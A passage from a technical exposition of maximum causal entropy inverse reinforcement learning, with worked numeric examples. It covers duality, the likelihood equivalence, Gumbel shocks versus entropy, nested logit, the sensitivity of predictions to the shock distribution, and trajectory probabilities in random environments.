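
For every θ, g(θ) is at least the highest causal entropy that a matching policy can achieve, because the penalty is zero for any policy that matches. Strong duality means that the smallest value of g equals that entropy. Strong duality normally requires a convex problem, and researchers appear to disagree about whether this one is convex. Ziebart and colleagues describe it as convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it is not convex in general.

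Both are right, because they use different variables. Suppose an agent moves left or right twice, a feature counts whether it went left both times, and the required average is 1/4. The agent can match this by going left with probability 1/2 at each step, or by going left with probability 1 at the first step and 1/4 at the second. Averaging the two policies step by step gives probabilities of 3/4 and 3/8, whose product is 9/32, which is too high. The set of matching policies is therefore not convex in the step-by-step probabilities that Gleave and Toyer use. But an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose one of the two policies, then follows it throughout, still matches the required average. This averages the probabilities P(A‖S) of whole action sequences, which are the variables in the 2010 paper. The feature totals are linear in these probabilities, and the causal entropy is concave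 in them.

Besides convexity, Ziebart and colleagues require two conditions, taken from a standard result known as Slater's condition. Some policy must achieve the required feature totals, and the distribution must give every action positive probability (full support).

Small samples can violate the requirement that the totals be achievable. Suppose ten people each decide whether to enter a lottery that pays out half the time. Eight enter and six win. If the feature is winning, its observed average is 0.6, but even a policy of always entering gives only 0.5. The weight on winning then increases without limit because no policy can close the gap. The remedy in the 2010 paper is to use the known transition probabilities when computing the observed averages too. Eight entrants would win four times on average, so F becomes 0.4, which a policy of entering 80% of the time achieves exactly.

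Full support fails when matching the data requires an action to have probability 1. If all ten people had entered, even the corrected average of 0.5 would require an infinite weight. Ziebart and colleagues suggest matching the averages only to within a small margin ε, which keeps the weights finite and allows for error in averages taken from few demonstrations. In the dual problem, the margin becomes a penalty on large weights.

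### The same weights from maximum likelihood

The dual problem has a second interpretation, which connects entropy to ordinary statistical estimation. Suppose an observer simply assumes that the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy for some θ, and looks for the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. Each recorded choice contributes

log π_t(a_t|s_t) = θ·f(s_t,a_t) + γ Σ P(s'|s_t,a_t) V_{t+1}(s') − V_t(s_t)

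We weight the contribution of step t by γ^t, sum over the steps and average over the demonstrations. If next states occur as often as the transition probabilities imply, the average V_{t+1} added at step t cancels the V_{t+1} subtracted at step t+1. The only state value left is the first, so the total is θ·F − E[V_0(s_0)], which equals −g(θ). Minimising the dual is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood.

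The gradient of this likelihood with respect to θ is F minus the feature totals that the current policy would produce. If demonstrators spend more time on motorways than the policy does, a gradient step raises the weight on motorways. At the maximum the difference is zero, so the policy meets the matching requirement. Since g(θ) is a maximum of functions that are linear in θ, it is convex, so following the gradient with suitable step sizes cannot end at an optimum that is only local.

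Gleave and Toyer qualify this equivalence in two ways. First, it is only approximate unless transitions are deterministic, because the next states in a finite sample do not occur in exact proportion to their probabilities, and the cancellation leaves a remainder. The lottery is an extreme case. The likelihood of the recorded choices depends only on how many people entered, so it has a finite maximum at an entry rate of 80%, while matching the raw number of wins has no solution. Second, when γ is below 1, the weights γ^t make later choices count for less, and the result is no longer the probability of the data in the usual sense.

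For example, a demonstrator faces a single choice and picks A 80% of the time and B otherwise. The only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, so F is 0.8. The soft-optimal probability of A is exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 1), and the dual is log(exp(θ) + 1) − 0.8θ. The dual is also the average log-loss, where log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the demonstrator's choice.

| Weight on A | Probability of A | Observed minus expected | Average log-loss |
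|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.069 | 0.513 |
| log 4 = 1.386 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.081 | 0.527 |

The optimal multiplier is log 4, because the demonstrator picks A four times as often as B. The log-loss there is 0.500, which equals the entropy of an 80–20 choice, as strong duality requires. The multiplier is also the rate at which the highest achievable entropy falls as the observed share of A rises. If that share rose from 80% to 81%, the entropy would fall by about 0.01 × log 4, or 0.014.

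With only two actions, the requirement alone fixes the policy, so maximising entropy has no effect. If we add a third action, C, which like B has a feature of 0, the policy gives A 80% and B and C 10% each, however the demonstrator divided its choices between B and C. The weight on A becomes log 8, or 2.08, although the demonstrator's preference for A is no stronger than before. So the size of a weight depends partly on which alternatives the observer lists.

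### A guarantee about the worst case

Ziebart and colleagues justify the even split with a theorem about prediction, which extends results by Grünwald and Dawid to sequential choices. The theorem concerns a game in which a forecaster announces probabilities for every action in every situation. An opponent then chooses the demonstrator's true policy, which can be any policy with feature totals F. The forecaster's loss is the log-loss summed over the steps. The maximum causal entropy policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss.

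A short proof follows from the cancellation in the likelihood (with γ = 1 for simplicity). The expected log-loss of the soft-optimal forecast depends on the opponent's policy only through F, so it is E[V_0(s_0)] − θ·F for every policy the opponent is allowed to choose. This value equals the maximum entropy. If the forecaster announces any other forecast, the opponent can choose the maximum entropy policy. The forecaster's expected log-loss is then higher than the maximum entropy, because a forecast that differs from the true policy has a higher expected log-loss than that policy's entropy.

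In the example with three actions, the forecast of 80%, 10% and 10% has a log-loss of 0.639 no matter how the demonstrator divides the remaining 20% between B and C. A forecaster who guesses 80%, 15% and 5% does better if the demonstrator favours B, but has a loss of 0.778 if the demonstrator never picks B. Ziebart and colleagues note that the guarantee does not hold for methods that maximise conditional or trajectory entropy and then average over future states.

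The theorem holds under premises that real data seldom satisfy exactly, and small departures can make the forecast much worse. One premise is that the observer knows the true averages. Suppose the 80% comes from a sample of 20 choices, and the demonstrator's long-run rate of picking A is 60%. A sample with at least 16 As would occur about 5% of the time. The forecast of 80% has an expected log-loss of 0.778 on future choices, compared with 0.693 for ignoring the data and forecasting 50%.

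Mistaken transition probabilities can do more damage. In the lottery example, tickets might actually win 80% of the time while the observer still believes they win 50% of the time. If half of the people enter, 40% of all the people win, and the observer concludes that 80% must have entered. The log-loss is 0.916, and more data will not reduce it.

If the observer omits a feature that matters, the theorem remains true, but its guarantee is weaker because the opponent has more policies to choose from. For example, if the demonstrator never picks C, adding a feature for B reduces the log-loss from 0.639 to 0.500. The guarantee of equal reward is more fragile than the guarantee about prediction, because it fails if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. Log-loss is also a choice, and it penalises confident errors heavily whether or not they matter to someone who uses the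 forecast.

### Tests on simulated demonstrators

The helicopter-hovering experiment in the 2010 paper evaluated controllers by their reward rather than by how well they predicted behaviour. It used five noisy demonstrations, each 100 time steps long, in a simulator with linear dynamics and random disturbances. The features were the squares and products of the state and action variables, so a controller that matches their expected values in the demonstrations has the same expected cost as the demonstrations under any quadratic cost function. Ziebart and colleagues learned a cost function from these demonstrations by maximum causal entropy, computed the optimal controller for it without the randomness of the soft-optimal policy, and measured that controller's performance on the true cost. It did better than the demonstrations, while the maximum-margin controller did badly.

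They state that with quadratic costs, the optimal policy for the learned reward can never do worse than the demonstrations. This is because the soft-optimal policy is then the optimal action plus Gaussian noise. Removing the noise leaves the average flight unchanged and reduces the variation around it, which can only lower a quadratic cost. This does not carry over to other problems. If a demonstrator picks the worse of two actions 80% of the time, the optimal policy for the learned reward picks it every time. The demonstrations also suited the method unusually well, because they came from an optimal controller with added noise, which is close to what the model assumes.

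Their other two experiments measured prediction. In one, three agents chase and avoid one another on a four-by-four grid. The models were trained on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested on one. Maximum causal entropy consistently predicted moves better than a model that conditions on all states and then averages over the unseen ones. With several agents the joint problem is no longer convex, so the method updated one agent at a time and may have missed the best solution.

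The remaining experiment simulated a mechanic who tests and replaces parts in a car that will not start, with features for the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. To generate the data, Ziebart and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the ordinary action values and picked the highest. This was a harder test than the helicopter because the demonstrator did not follow the model exactly. The method still outperformed the baseline with a tenth of the training data, but the baseline only counted how often each action had occurred. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), goes beyond simulations and applies the approach to more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving and several weeks of indoor pedestrian movement.

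### Problems without a last step

The backward recursion needs a final step to start from, and many problems have none. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*, point out that an approach based on the probabilities of whole paths fails on such problems. A single infinite path typically has probability zero, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity. Undiscounted causal entropy also grows without limit with the number of steps.

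Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, solved this by discounting both the entropy and the features. With n actions, each step contributes at most log n of entropy, so the discounted total is at most (log n)/(1 − γ). The policy no longer depends on time, and Q and V are the fixed point of the soft Bellman recursion instead of the result of a backward pass. Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the theory further, added a long-run average version, and showed that both versions become convex problems after a change of variables. They tried three algorithms on a simple queueing network inspired by air traffic management.

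The new variable is the occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Its sum over actions, ν(s), is the share of time spent in s, and the policy is the ratio ν(s,a)/ν(s). The observer can then choose ν directly, provided that it balances the flow into and out of every state:

ν(s) = (1 − γ) P(s_0 = s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a') ν(s',a')

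This constraint and the feature totals are linear in ν. Up to the constant factor 1/(1 − γ), the causal entropy is −Σ ν(s,a) log(ν(s,a)/ν(s)), which is concave in ν. By contrast, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) notes that finding a policy that maximises the entropy of whole trajectories is a non-convex problem even in an ordinary MDP.

Without discounting, the recursion loses the factor γ that guarantees convergence. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, restore the guarantee for mean-field games, in which each of very many agents responds to the distribution of the whole population over states. In equilibrium, the agents' behaviour keeps that distribution constant. The observer takes the distribution from the data and, among the policies that preserve it and match the long-run feature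 averages, looks for the one with the highest average causal entropy per step. These averages exist because Alkır and colleagues assume that every policy eventually settles into a stable pattern of state visits that does not depend on the starting state.

For a flexible class of reward functions, the soft Bellman equation can be made to contract by changing the transition probabilities. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, its next state is drawn from one common distribution with probability at least ε. This common part adds the same constant to every action value, which doesn't change the softmax. Subtracting the common part from the transition probabilities leaves weights that sum to 1 − ε, and this sum acts as the discount factor. In simulations of spreading malware and of consumer choice, the recovered policies came close to those that generated the data.

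Both mean-field papers assume demonstrators in an exact equilibrium, who take only actions that are optimal for the unknown reward. This can conflict with the full-support condition, because finite weights give every action positive probability. If some action is strictly worse than the best one, the resulting policy earns less than the demonstrators do and cannot match their features. Alkır and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the dual problem has the same value as the original one. This still holds, but no finite weights attain that value in this case, so an algorithm that tries to match the feature averages exactly will keep increasing the weights, as it would for a demonstrator who always picks A.

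## Why shocks and entropy give the same policy, and when they stop doing so

The econometric agent and the maximum entropy observer solve different problems, so it helps to put both in the same form before comparing them. The part of the Lagrangian that depends on the policy can serve as the goal of an agent who faces no shocks. With r in place of θ·f and a temperature σ, this agent chooses its action probabilities to maximise

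E[Σ γ^t (r(s_t,a_t) + σH(π(·|s_t)))]

In each state it picks a list of probabilities q instead of a single action. Its Bellman equation is

V(s) = max [Σ q(a) Q(s,a) + σH(q)]

where Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), as before. With Q/σ in place of x, the relative entropy identity used in the backward induction shows that the best list is the softmax of the action values and that V(s) is their log-sum-exp.

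The agent with Gumbel shocks never considers entropy. But the expected shock of a chosen action is −σ log π(a|s), so the average shock it collects in state s is

Σ π(a|s) (−σ log π(a|s)) = σH(π(·|s))

Its value V(s) is the average action value plus this amount, which matches the other agent's equation term by term. The recursion has only one solution, so both agents have the same values and the same policy.

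In the worker's problem with σ = 1, the average action value in the old job is 17.872. Shocks add an average of 0.554 for workers who retrain and 0.855 for those who stay, or 0.682 overall. The entropy of the choice between retraining and staying is also 0.682, so both agents have a value of 17.872 + 0.682 = 18.554.

Kang states the result as a theorem about two models with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution, reward and discount factor. In one model, the shocks are independent Gumbel variables with scale 1 and mean zero. In the other, the entropy term has weight 1. The two models then have the same action values, policy and joint distribution over observable states and actions. The equivalence predates this theorem. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, credit it to a 2015 paper by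 Ermon and colleagues.

For shocks of any other scale, the entropy weight has to equal that scale. If the shocks have scale 2 and the observer assumes an entropy weight of 1, the observer can still reproduce the policy by halving the reward. The result also applies to feature matching. When finite weights θ exist, the policy with the highest causal entropy is the one an agent with reward θ·f and Gumbel shocks of scale 1 would follow.

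### What the entropy term stands for

We cannot distinguish the two agents from any record of states and actions, but they would respond differently to some offers. In the single choice between actions worth 1 and 0, with σ = 1, each agent picks the better action 73% of the time. Someone could offer to make this choice for the agent by a lottery with the same odds. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, including shocks or entropy.

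| | Chooses freely | Accepts the lottery | Commits to the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with private shocks | 1.313 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Agent who values randomness | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1 |

The lottery's outcome doesn't depend on the shocks, so an agent with private information gets only the average value of the two actions, while an agent who values randomness loses nothing. Better data could also distinguish the two agents. If a garage began to record the drivers' reports that Rust had in mind, those reports should help to predict engine replacements by a manager who acted on them, but not by one who randomised for its own sake.

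Rawat and Rust object to the taste for randomness. They argue that in random utility theory, people care about a policy only because of the rewards it brings. The example supports them, since the agent who values randomness gives up 0.269 of expected reward, compared with always taking the better action, just to be unpredictable. A goalkeeper or a poker player has good reason to be unpredictable, but that is because opponents would exploit a pattern, and the benefit of avoiding this belongs in the reward. Rawat and Rust also mention a model in which entropy measures the cost of acquiring information. The entropy term has a practical use in reinforcement learning too. Haarnoja and colleagues added it in 2017 to keep a learning algorithm trying every action.

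In Ziebart's derivation, entropy describes only the observer's ignorance, so the objection does not apply. But the guarantee about log-loss applies only to the environment in which the observer measured the averages. If a road closes, the feature totals will change, and nothing in the entropy derivation implies that the multipliers θ will stay the same. An economist can justify holding θ fixed on the grounds that it represents the driver's preferences, and that the closure affects neither these nor the distribution of the shocks. An observer who uses the same θ for the new road network is making the same assumption about the driver.

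The interpretation also matters to an engineer who trains a machine on the recovered reward. If the workers' choices reflect private information that the machine will not have, the machine should retrain every time, because randomizing with the workers' odds would only lower its reward. If the workers value randomness and the machine is meant to serve that preference, it should copy their odds.

### Other shocks and other regularisers

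Most of the argument survives if the shocks are not Gumbel. Write M(Q) for the expected value of the largest total Q(a) + ε(a) in a state. Imagine that the agent first fixes the share q(a) of occasions on which it will take each action, and then decides which action to take for each list of shocks. Let B(q) be the highest average shock it can collect while keeping to those shares. Its expected total is then Σ q(a)Q(a) + B(q). An optimal agent also picks the best shares, so

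M(Q) = max [Σ q(a) Q(a) + B(q)]

An agent with additive shocks therefore chooses like an agent without shocks who receives a bonus B(q) for spreading its choices. The bonus is concave in the shares because an agent who tosses a coin to decide between two rules gets the average of their shares and the average of their shocks, and the best rule for the averaged shares does at least as well. For Gumbel shocks, B(q) is σH(q).

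Chiong, Galichon and Shum (2021), in *Duality in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive this relation from convex analysis. The function −B is the convex conjugate of M, meaning that −B(q) is the largest value of Σ q(a)Q(a) − M(Q) over all lists of action values Q. Conjugate functions determine each other. The slopes of M are the choice probabilities, a result that Rust credits to Williams and to Daly and Zachary. The slopes of −B at the observed probabilities give the action values, up to a constant added to all of them, provided that the shocks can make any action the best one. Chiong and colleagues call −B a generalised entropy function because it is minus the entropy in the Gumbel case. They compute it for practically any known shock distribution with a linear program that assigns shocks to actions, the same program that Shapley and Shubik used in 1971 to match the two sides of a market.

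Machine learning researchers reach the same structure by subtracting a convex function of the action probabilities, called the regulariser, from the expected value. Geist and colleagues set out the theory for MDPs in 2019, and *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) applies it to planning algorithms. Maximising the regularised value gives a smoothed maximum of the action values, and its gradient with respect to those values is the policy. According to *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), the smoothed maximum also has the two properties of log-sum-exp used to prove that the soft Bellman recursion contracts, so that proof works for every such regulariser.

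A quadratic regulariser gives a simple alternative to Shannon entropy. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives it as an example under the name negative Tsallis entropy. With a coefficient τ, the bonus is

B(q) = (τ/2)(1 − Σ q(a)²)

When one of two actions is better by x, the optimal policy takes it with probability 1/2 + x/(2τ), up to a maximum of 1. A shock model produces the same choices if the difference between the two shocks is uniformly distributed between −τ and τ. With values 1 and 0 and τ = 2, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.75, and the shock to the chosen action averages 0.375. Unlike a softmax, this policy gives the worse action zero probability whenever x is at least τ, which in this example happens when τ is 1 or less.

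Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2002 that every additive shock distribution with a positive density has a matching regulariser, but that some regularisers have no matching shocks. With four or more actions, for example, no shock distribution reproduces the choices of an agent whose bonus is Σ log q(a). In a shock model, an improvement in action b draws fewer choices away from a when a third action c is already attractive, because some of those choices have already gone to c. Under the logarithmic bonus, the opposite can happen if a fourth action is chosen almost all the time. An observer who picks a regulariser for convenience may therefore be unable to explain it by private information.

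A wide range of shock distributions have corresponding regularisers, but Shannon entropy requires the choice probabilities that Gumbel shocks produce. If the true shocks are normal, an observer who maximises causal entropy will generally predict a different policy from the agent's. Using a separate feature for every state-action pair can hide this mistake, because the observer can then reproduce any policy that gives every action positive probability. The mistake then appears only when the payoffs or the available actions change.

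### When the shocks have to be Gumbel

Suppose that the shocks are independent draws from one distribution and that the agent has at least three actions. In 1977 the psychologist John Yellott showed that the choice probabilities are then a softmax for all action values only if the distribution is Gumbel.

With two actions, other shock distributions also give the softmax, because only the difference between the shocks matters. For example, reversing the sign of both Gumbel shocks puts the long tail on the left but leaves the distribution of their difference unchanged. If the actions are worth 1 and 0, the better one still has probability 0.731. Data on choices between pairs of options therefore cannot distinguish the two models. If we add a third action worth 0, the best action has probability 0.576 under the softmax and 0.617 under the reversed shocks.

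Yellott also characterised the Gumbel distribution by what happens when someone copies every option. Consider a person who chooses between one cup each of tea, coffee and milk, and then between ten cups of each. It seems natural that the chance of taking tea should stay the same. Under the softmax it does, because the factor of ten cancels. In a shock model where every cup has its own shock, the best of k cups has the distribution F(x)^k, where F is the distribution for one cup. The choice between drinks stays the same if taking the best of k merely shifts F by a constant. We can write

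F(x) = exp(−exp(−g(x)))

for some increasing function g. Raising F to the power k then subtracts log k from g(x) at every x. Shifting F by a constant can have this effect for every k only if g is a straight line, which makes F a Gumbel distribution. The shift is σ log k.

Yellott's theorem requires shocks that are independent across actions. Adding the same random amount to every shock never changes which action is chosen, so correlated shocks can produce a softmax without being Gumbel. More often, correlation changes the choice probabilities, and it can do so even when each shock is Gumbel on its own.

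### Duplicate actions and overlapping routes

Copying only one action changes the probabilities a softmax gives to the original choices, although copying every action does not. In the standard example from econometrics, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus and takes each half of the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The softmax gives all three options a probability of 1/3, so car use falls from 50% to 33%. Most people would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to share the other half.

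The cause is a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two actions depend only on the values of those two actions. The car and the red bus have equal values, so their probabilities must stay equal whatever other options are available. The shock model is wrong to give the blue bus its own shock, as if the commuter had fresh reasons to like or dislike it. The reasons that matter, such as rain or a heavy bag, apply equally to both buses. Shannon entropy has the same flaw because it treats the red and blue buses as no more alike than a bus and a car.

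In the nested logit model, the two buses share part of their shock. A number μ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the shock remains separate for each bus. The pair is worth Q + μσ log 2, where Q is the value of one bus, and the car's probability is 1/(1 + 2^μ).

| μ | Correlation between the buses' shocks | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
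| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Collecting data after the blue bus arrives does not solve the problem. If half of the commuters drive and a quarter take each bus, a maximum entropy observer with a feature for the car matches these shares by giving driving a weight of log 2. If the company then withdraws the blue bus, the observer will use the same weight to predict that two thirds of commuters will drive.

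In a sequential problem, a duplicate action counts again in every later period. Suppose the worker's old job has two identical desks, and a modeller lists staying at each desk as a separate action with its own Gumbel shock. The job and the workers are unchanged, but if the second desk is available for only one period, the share of workers who retrain in that period falls from 57% to 40%. If both desks are available in every period, the soft value of the old job rises from 18.554 to 19.489, and the share falls to 23%.

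Road networks contain partial duplicates, because many routes share most of their length. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) gives an example with three routes. One is a single link with a reward of −5. The other two share a link with a reward of −4, then split onto separate final links with a reward of −1 each. All three routes have the same total reward, so maximum causal entropy gives each a probability of 1/3. If the final links become very short, the two overlapping routes are practically one, and it would be more reasonable to give the separate route a probability near 1/2 and the other two about 1/4 each.

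Their remedy is a generalised causal entropy, which replaces −log π(a|s) with −log G(π(a|s)|s) for a function G that can differ between states. To keep a recursion in closed form, they require log G(p|s) to equal μ(s) log p plus a constant for each state, which in effect gives each state its own temperature. If μ is below 1 where the two routes split and equals 1 elsewhere, the separate route has a probability of 1/(1 + 2^μ), as the car does in the nested logit. The odds between two routes can now also depend on a third. For example, suppose μ is 0.5 at the split, and one of the two final links improves from −4 to 0 while the other stays at −1. The odds of taking the route with the unchanged link rather than the separate route then fall from 1 to about 0.35 (the paper gives 0.4). Under standard maximum causal entropy they would stay at 1.

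The remedy works only between states. Within any one state the policy is still a softmax, so a car, a red bus and a blue bus of equal value each get probability 1/3 if the commuter chooses among them in a single step. To avoid this, the modeller has to split the decision into two steps, first car or bus and then the colour, which requires knowing in advance which actions are near-duplicates. The generalised entropy that Chiong and colleagues describe can handle all three options in one step, but the modeller has to specify how the shocks are correlated.

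Mai and colleagues tested their model on 1,832 taxi journeys through a network of 7,288 road links, using 80% of the journeys for training. The reward depended on travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of links. The temperatures depended on how many links meet at each point and on a measure of how much routes overlap there.

| Result on the remaining journeys | Standard model | Generalised model |
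|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −566.4 | −523.4 |
| Average share of a journey on the predicted route | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Journeys at least 90% on the predicted route | 63.5% | 67.1% |

The gain in log-likelihood is about 0.12 per journey, so the generalised model gives a typical journey a probability about 12% higher than the standard model does. Overfitting cannot explain an improvement on new journeys. But the generalised model also used information about the road layout that the standard model's reward function lacked, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the change in entropy.

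Mai and colleagues also prove that their policy has the smallest worst-case loss when −log G replaces the usual log-loss. This extends the interpretation of entropy as ignorance but makes it less appealing, because the observer must now decide how heavily to count prediction errors in each state, and the feature averages alone do not determine that.

### How much predictions depend on the shock distribution

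When the observed state takes only finitely many values, researchers cannot recover the full distribution of the shocks from choice data. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, developed a way to measure how much a prediction depends on the assumed distribution. Researchers use that assumption twice, first to estimate rewards from observed choices and then to predict what people with those rewards would do after a change in policy.

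Suppose that half of all customers choose B when A and B cost the same, and that 26.9% choose B when A is a dollar cheaper. Gumbel shocks, normal shocks, and shocks whose difference is uniform all fit both numbers exactly. The table gives B's predicted share at discounts that nobody has yet offered. The last column allows any shock distribution that fits the two observations and doesn't change with the price.

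| Discount on A | Gumbel | Normal | Uniform difference | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 37.8% | 37.9% | 38.4% | 26.9–50% |
| $2 | 11.9% | 10.9% | 3.8% | 0–26.9% |
| $4 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 0–26.9% |

The three familiar distributions give nearly the same predictions between the observed prices. Outside that range, the prediction depends on how many customers have a very strong private reason to prefer B, and the data contain no information about that. Christensen and Connault similarly describe predicted choice probabilities as essentially the probabilities of tail events that the data do not contain.

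Their method is intermediate between assuming a single shock distribution and assuming none. The researcher starts with the Gumbel distribution and allows every distribution within a chosen distance δ of it, measured by relative entropy or a similar quantity. The method then finds the smallest and largest predictions that any of these distributions can produce while matching the observed choices and satisfying the Bellman equation before and after the policy change. For given rewards and values, the search over distributions reduces to a convex problem with a fixed number of unknowns. As δ grows, the range widens to the full set of predictions compatible with the data and the rest of the model.

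For very small δ, the range extends about equally far in both directions from the Gumbel prediction, by an amount proportional to the square root of δ. In the dynamic choice example of their 2019 version, Christensen and Connault find that larger departures can have markedly asymmetric effects, which a calculation based on small changes would miss. Reporting only a Gumbel estimate and its standard error leaves out this source of uncertainty, because the standard error assumes that the distribution is right. The method varies the shape of the shock distribution but keeps the shocks additive and conditionally independent, so the range does not allow for shocks that persist.

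Welfare estimates depend on the shock distribution even at prices where everyone's choices are known. Christensen and Connault point out that choice shares do not determine the expected value of the best option, which economists call the social surplus. In the example, with A a dollar cheaper, the surplus relative to B's value is $1.31 with Gumbel shocks, $1.27 with normal shocks and $1.16 with a uniform difference. Changes in surplus are less sensitive to the distribution. Because the slope of the surplus is the choice probability, the gain from the first dollar of discount is the area under the curve of A's share between the two prices, which is about $0.62 in all three cases. Even without any assumption about the shape of the shocks, the two observations put the gain between $0.50 and $0.73.

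## The probability of a whole trajectory, with and without chance in the environment

The soft-optimal policy gives a probability for each action. To predict a driver's route across a city, an observer needs the probability of a whole trajectory, which means multiplying the action probabilities along the way. Take σ = 1 and no discounting (γ = 1), and suppose that every trajectory ends in a state with value zero. As in the likelihood calculation, each action contributes

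log π(a_t|s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + E[V(s_{t+1})|s_t,a_t] − V(s_t)

Let R be the total reward along the trajectory. Adding up these logarithms, and both adding and subtracting V(s_{t+1}) at each step, gives

Σ log π(a_t|s_t) = R − V(s_0) − Σ (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})|s_t,a_t])

Each term in the last sum is how much better the next state turned out than the agent could expect when it acted, so the sum measures luck. A driver who meets only green lights collects more reward than one who makes the same turns and meets red ones. If the lights give neither driver a reason to turn elsewhere, their choices are equally probable, and subtracting luck removes the difference in reward. Luck has an expected value of zero, but its average in a finite sample is usually not zero, and this remainder makes feature matching differ from maximum likelihood.

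### When every action has one possible result

In a deterministic environment there is no luck, so the probability of a trajectory is

P(trajectory) = exp(R)/exp(V(s_0))

In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory with total reward R is exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories from the starting state. A trajectory that earns one unit more reward than another is therefore e (about 2.7) times as probable. This is Ziebart and Maas's 2008 model, which maximises trajectory entropy subject to feature matching. The denominator equals exp(V) at the starting state, because exponentiating the soft Bellman recursion gives exp(V(s)) = Σ exp(r(s,a)) exp(V(s')), and the same equation can be substituted for each exp(V(s')) until every trajectory has ended.

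That sum can have infinitely many terms, because a driver can circle a block any number of times. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) start from Gumbel shocks in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and point out that the sum can be computed without listing the trajectories, because the exponentials of the values satisfy a system of linear equations, one for each location. Suppose a driver at a junction can leave for a reward of 0 or circle the block for a reward of −1. Trajectories with 0, 1, 2 and more circuits have weights 1, e^−1, e^−2 and so on, which add up to 1.582. Solving the single equation z = 1 + e^−1 z gives the same total.

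Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues state that the values exist whenever the matrix of this system is invertible, but invertibility is not enough. If each circuit has a reward of 0.5, the equation becomes z = 1 + 1.649z. Its solution is −1.54, which is not the exponential of any real number, and the true sum over trajectories is infinite.

### Taxi routes

Ziebart and Maas tested their model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues report that the study tested predictions of the next turn, the route and the destination, and compared the model with Markov models, which predict the next road from how often drivers have made each move before.

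Destination prediction shows what the trajectory formula adds. For a driver heading to d, the probability of the route so far is

exp(reward so far + V_d(current location) − V_d(start))

where V_d is the soft value computed for destination d. Suppose a driver has spent 6 units of cost. The value of the trip to the airport was −10 at the start and is −5 now, while the value of the trip to the station was −8 and is −7 now. The exponents are −6 − 5 + 10 = −1 for the airport and −6 − 7 + 8 = −5 for the station. If both destinations were equally common beforehand, the airport is now e^4, or about 55, times as likely. The route so far is a small detour on the way to the airport and a large one on the way to the station.

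Chance hardly matters for these predictions, because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues assume in their model that drivers always reach the next location they choose. They consider this reasonable and suggest only autonomous vehicles as an exception. Travel times vary, but a delay that leaves the driver's later options unchanged affects only the average penalty for taking a road, which the reward can include.

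### A gamble

The exponential formula is wrong when chance affects which state comes next. Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a gamble that leads with equal chance to a state with a reward of 3 or one with a reward of −3. The gamble has an expected value of 0, so the soft-optimal policy takes it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%.

One can extend the 2008 model to random environments by multiplying exp(R) by the probability of the chance events along the trajectory and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives this version and calls its treatment of chance one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks. The table compares this version with the soft-optimal policy.

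| Trajectory | Total reward | Luck | Soft-optimal probability | Chance × exp(reward), rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.213 |
| Gamble and win | 3 | 3 | 0.134 | 0.785 |
| Gamble and lose | −3 | −3 | 0.134 | 0.002 |

In the last column, the agent gambles 79% of the time and wins 99.8% of its gambles, although the coin is fair. No policy can produce these trajectories, because a policy controls the action but not the coin. The average reward in that column is 2.56. An agent that gambled 79% of the time with the fair coin would earn 0.21, compared with 0.73 for the soft-optimal policy.

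Osa and colleagues explain that the error arises because multiplying by the transition probabilities has the same effect as adding their logarithms to the reward. The model then treats the agent as if it could choose how the coin lands, with a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. This penalty is small compared with the 6 units by which a win exceeds a loss.

They also write that causal entropy removes a "bonus entropy" for random environments. That bonus arises in a slightly different model, which keeps the coin fair and maximises trajectory entropy. There the gamble gets a bonus of log 2 for the coin's own uncertainty, and the agent gambles 42% of the time. Weighting trajectories by chance times exp(R) gives no such bonus. If both sides of the coin gave the same reward, their weights would add up to the weight of getting that reward for certain, and the agent would gamble exactly as often as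 under the soft-optimal policy. The weighted model favours actions that could lead to good outcomes, and randomness affects its choices only when the outcomes differ in value.

### How large the error is

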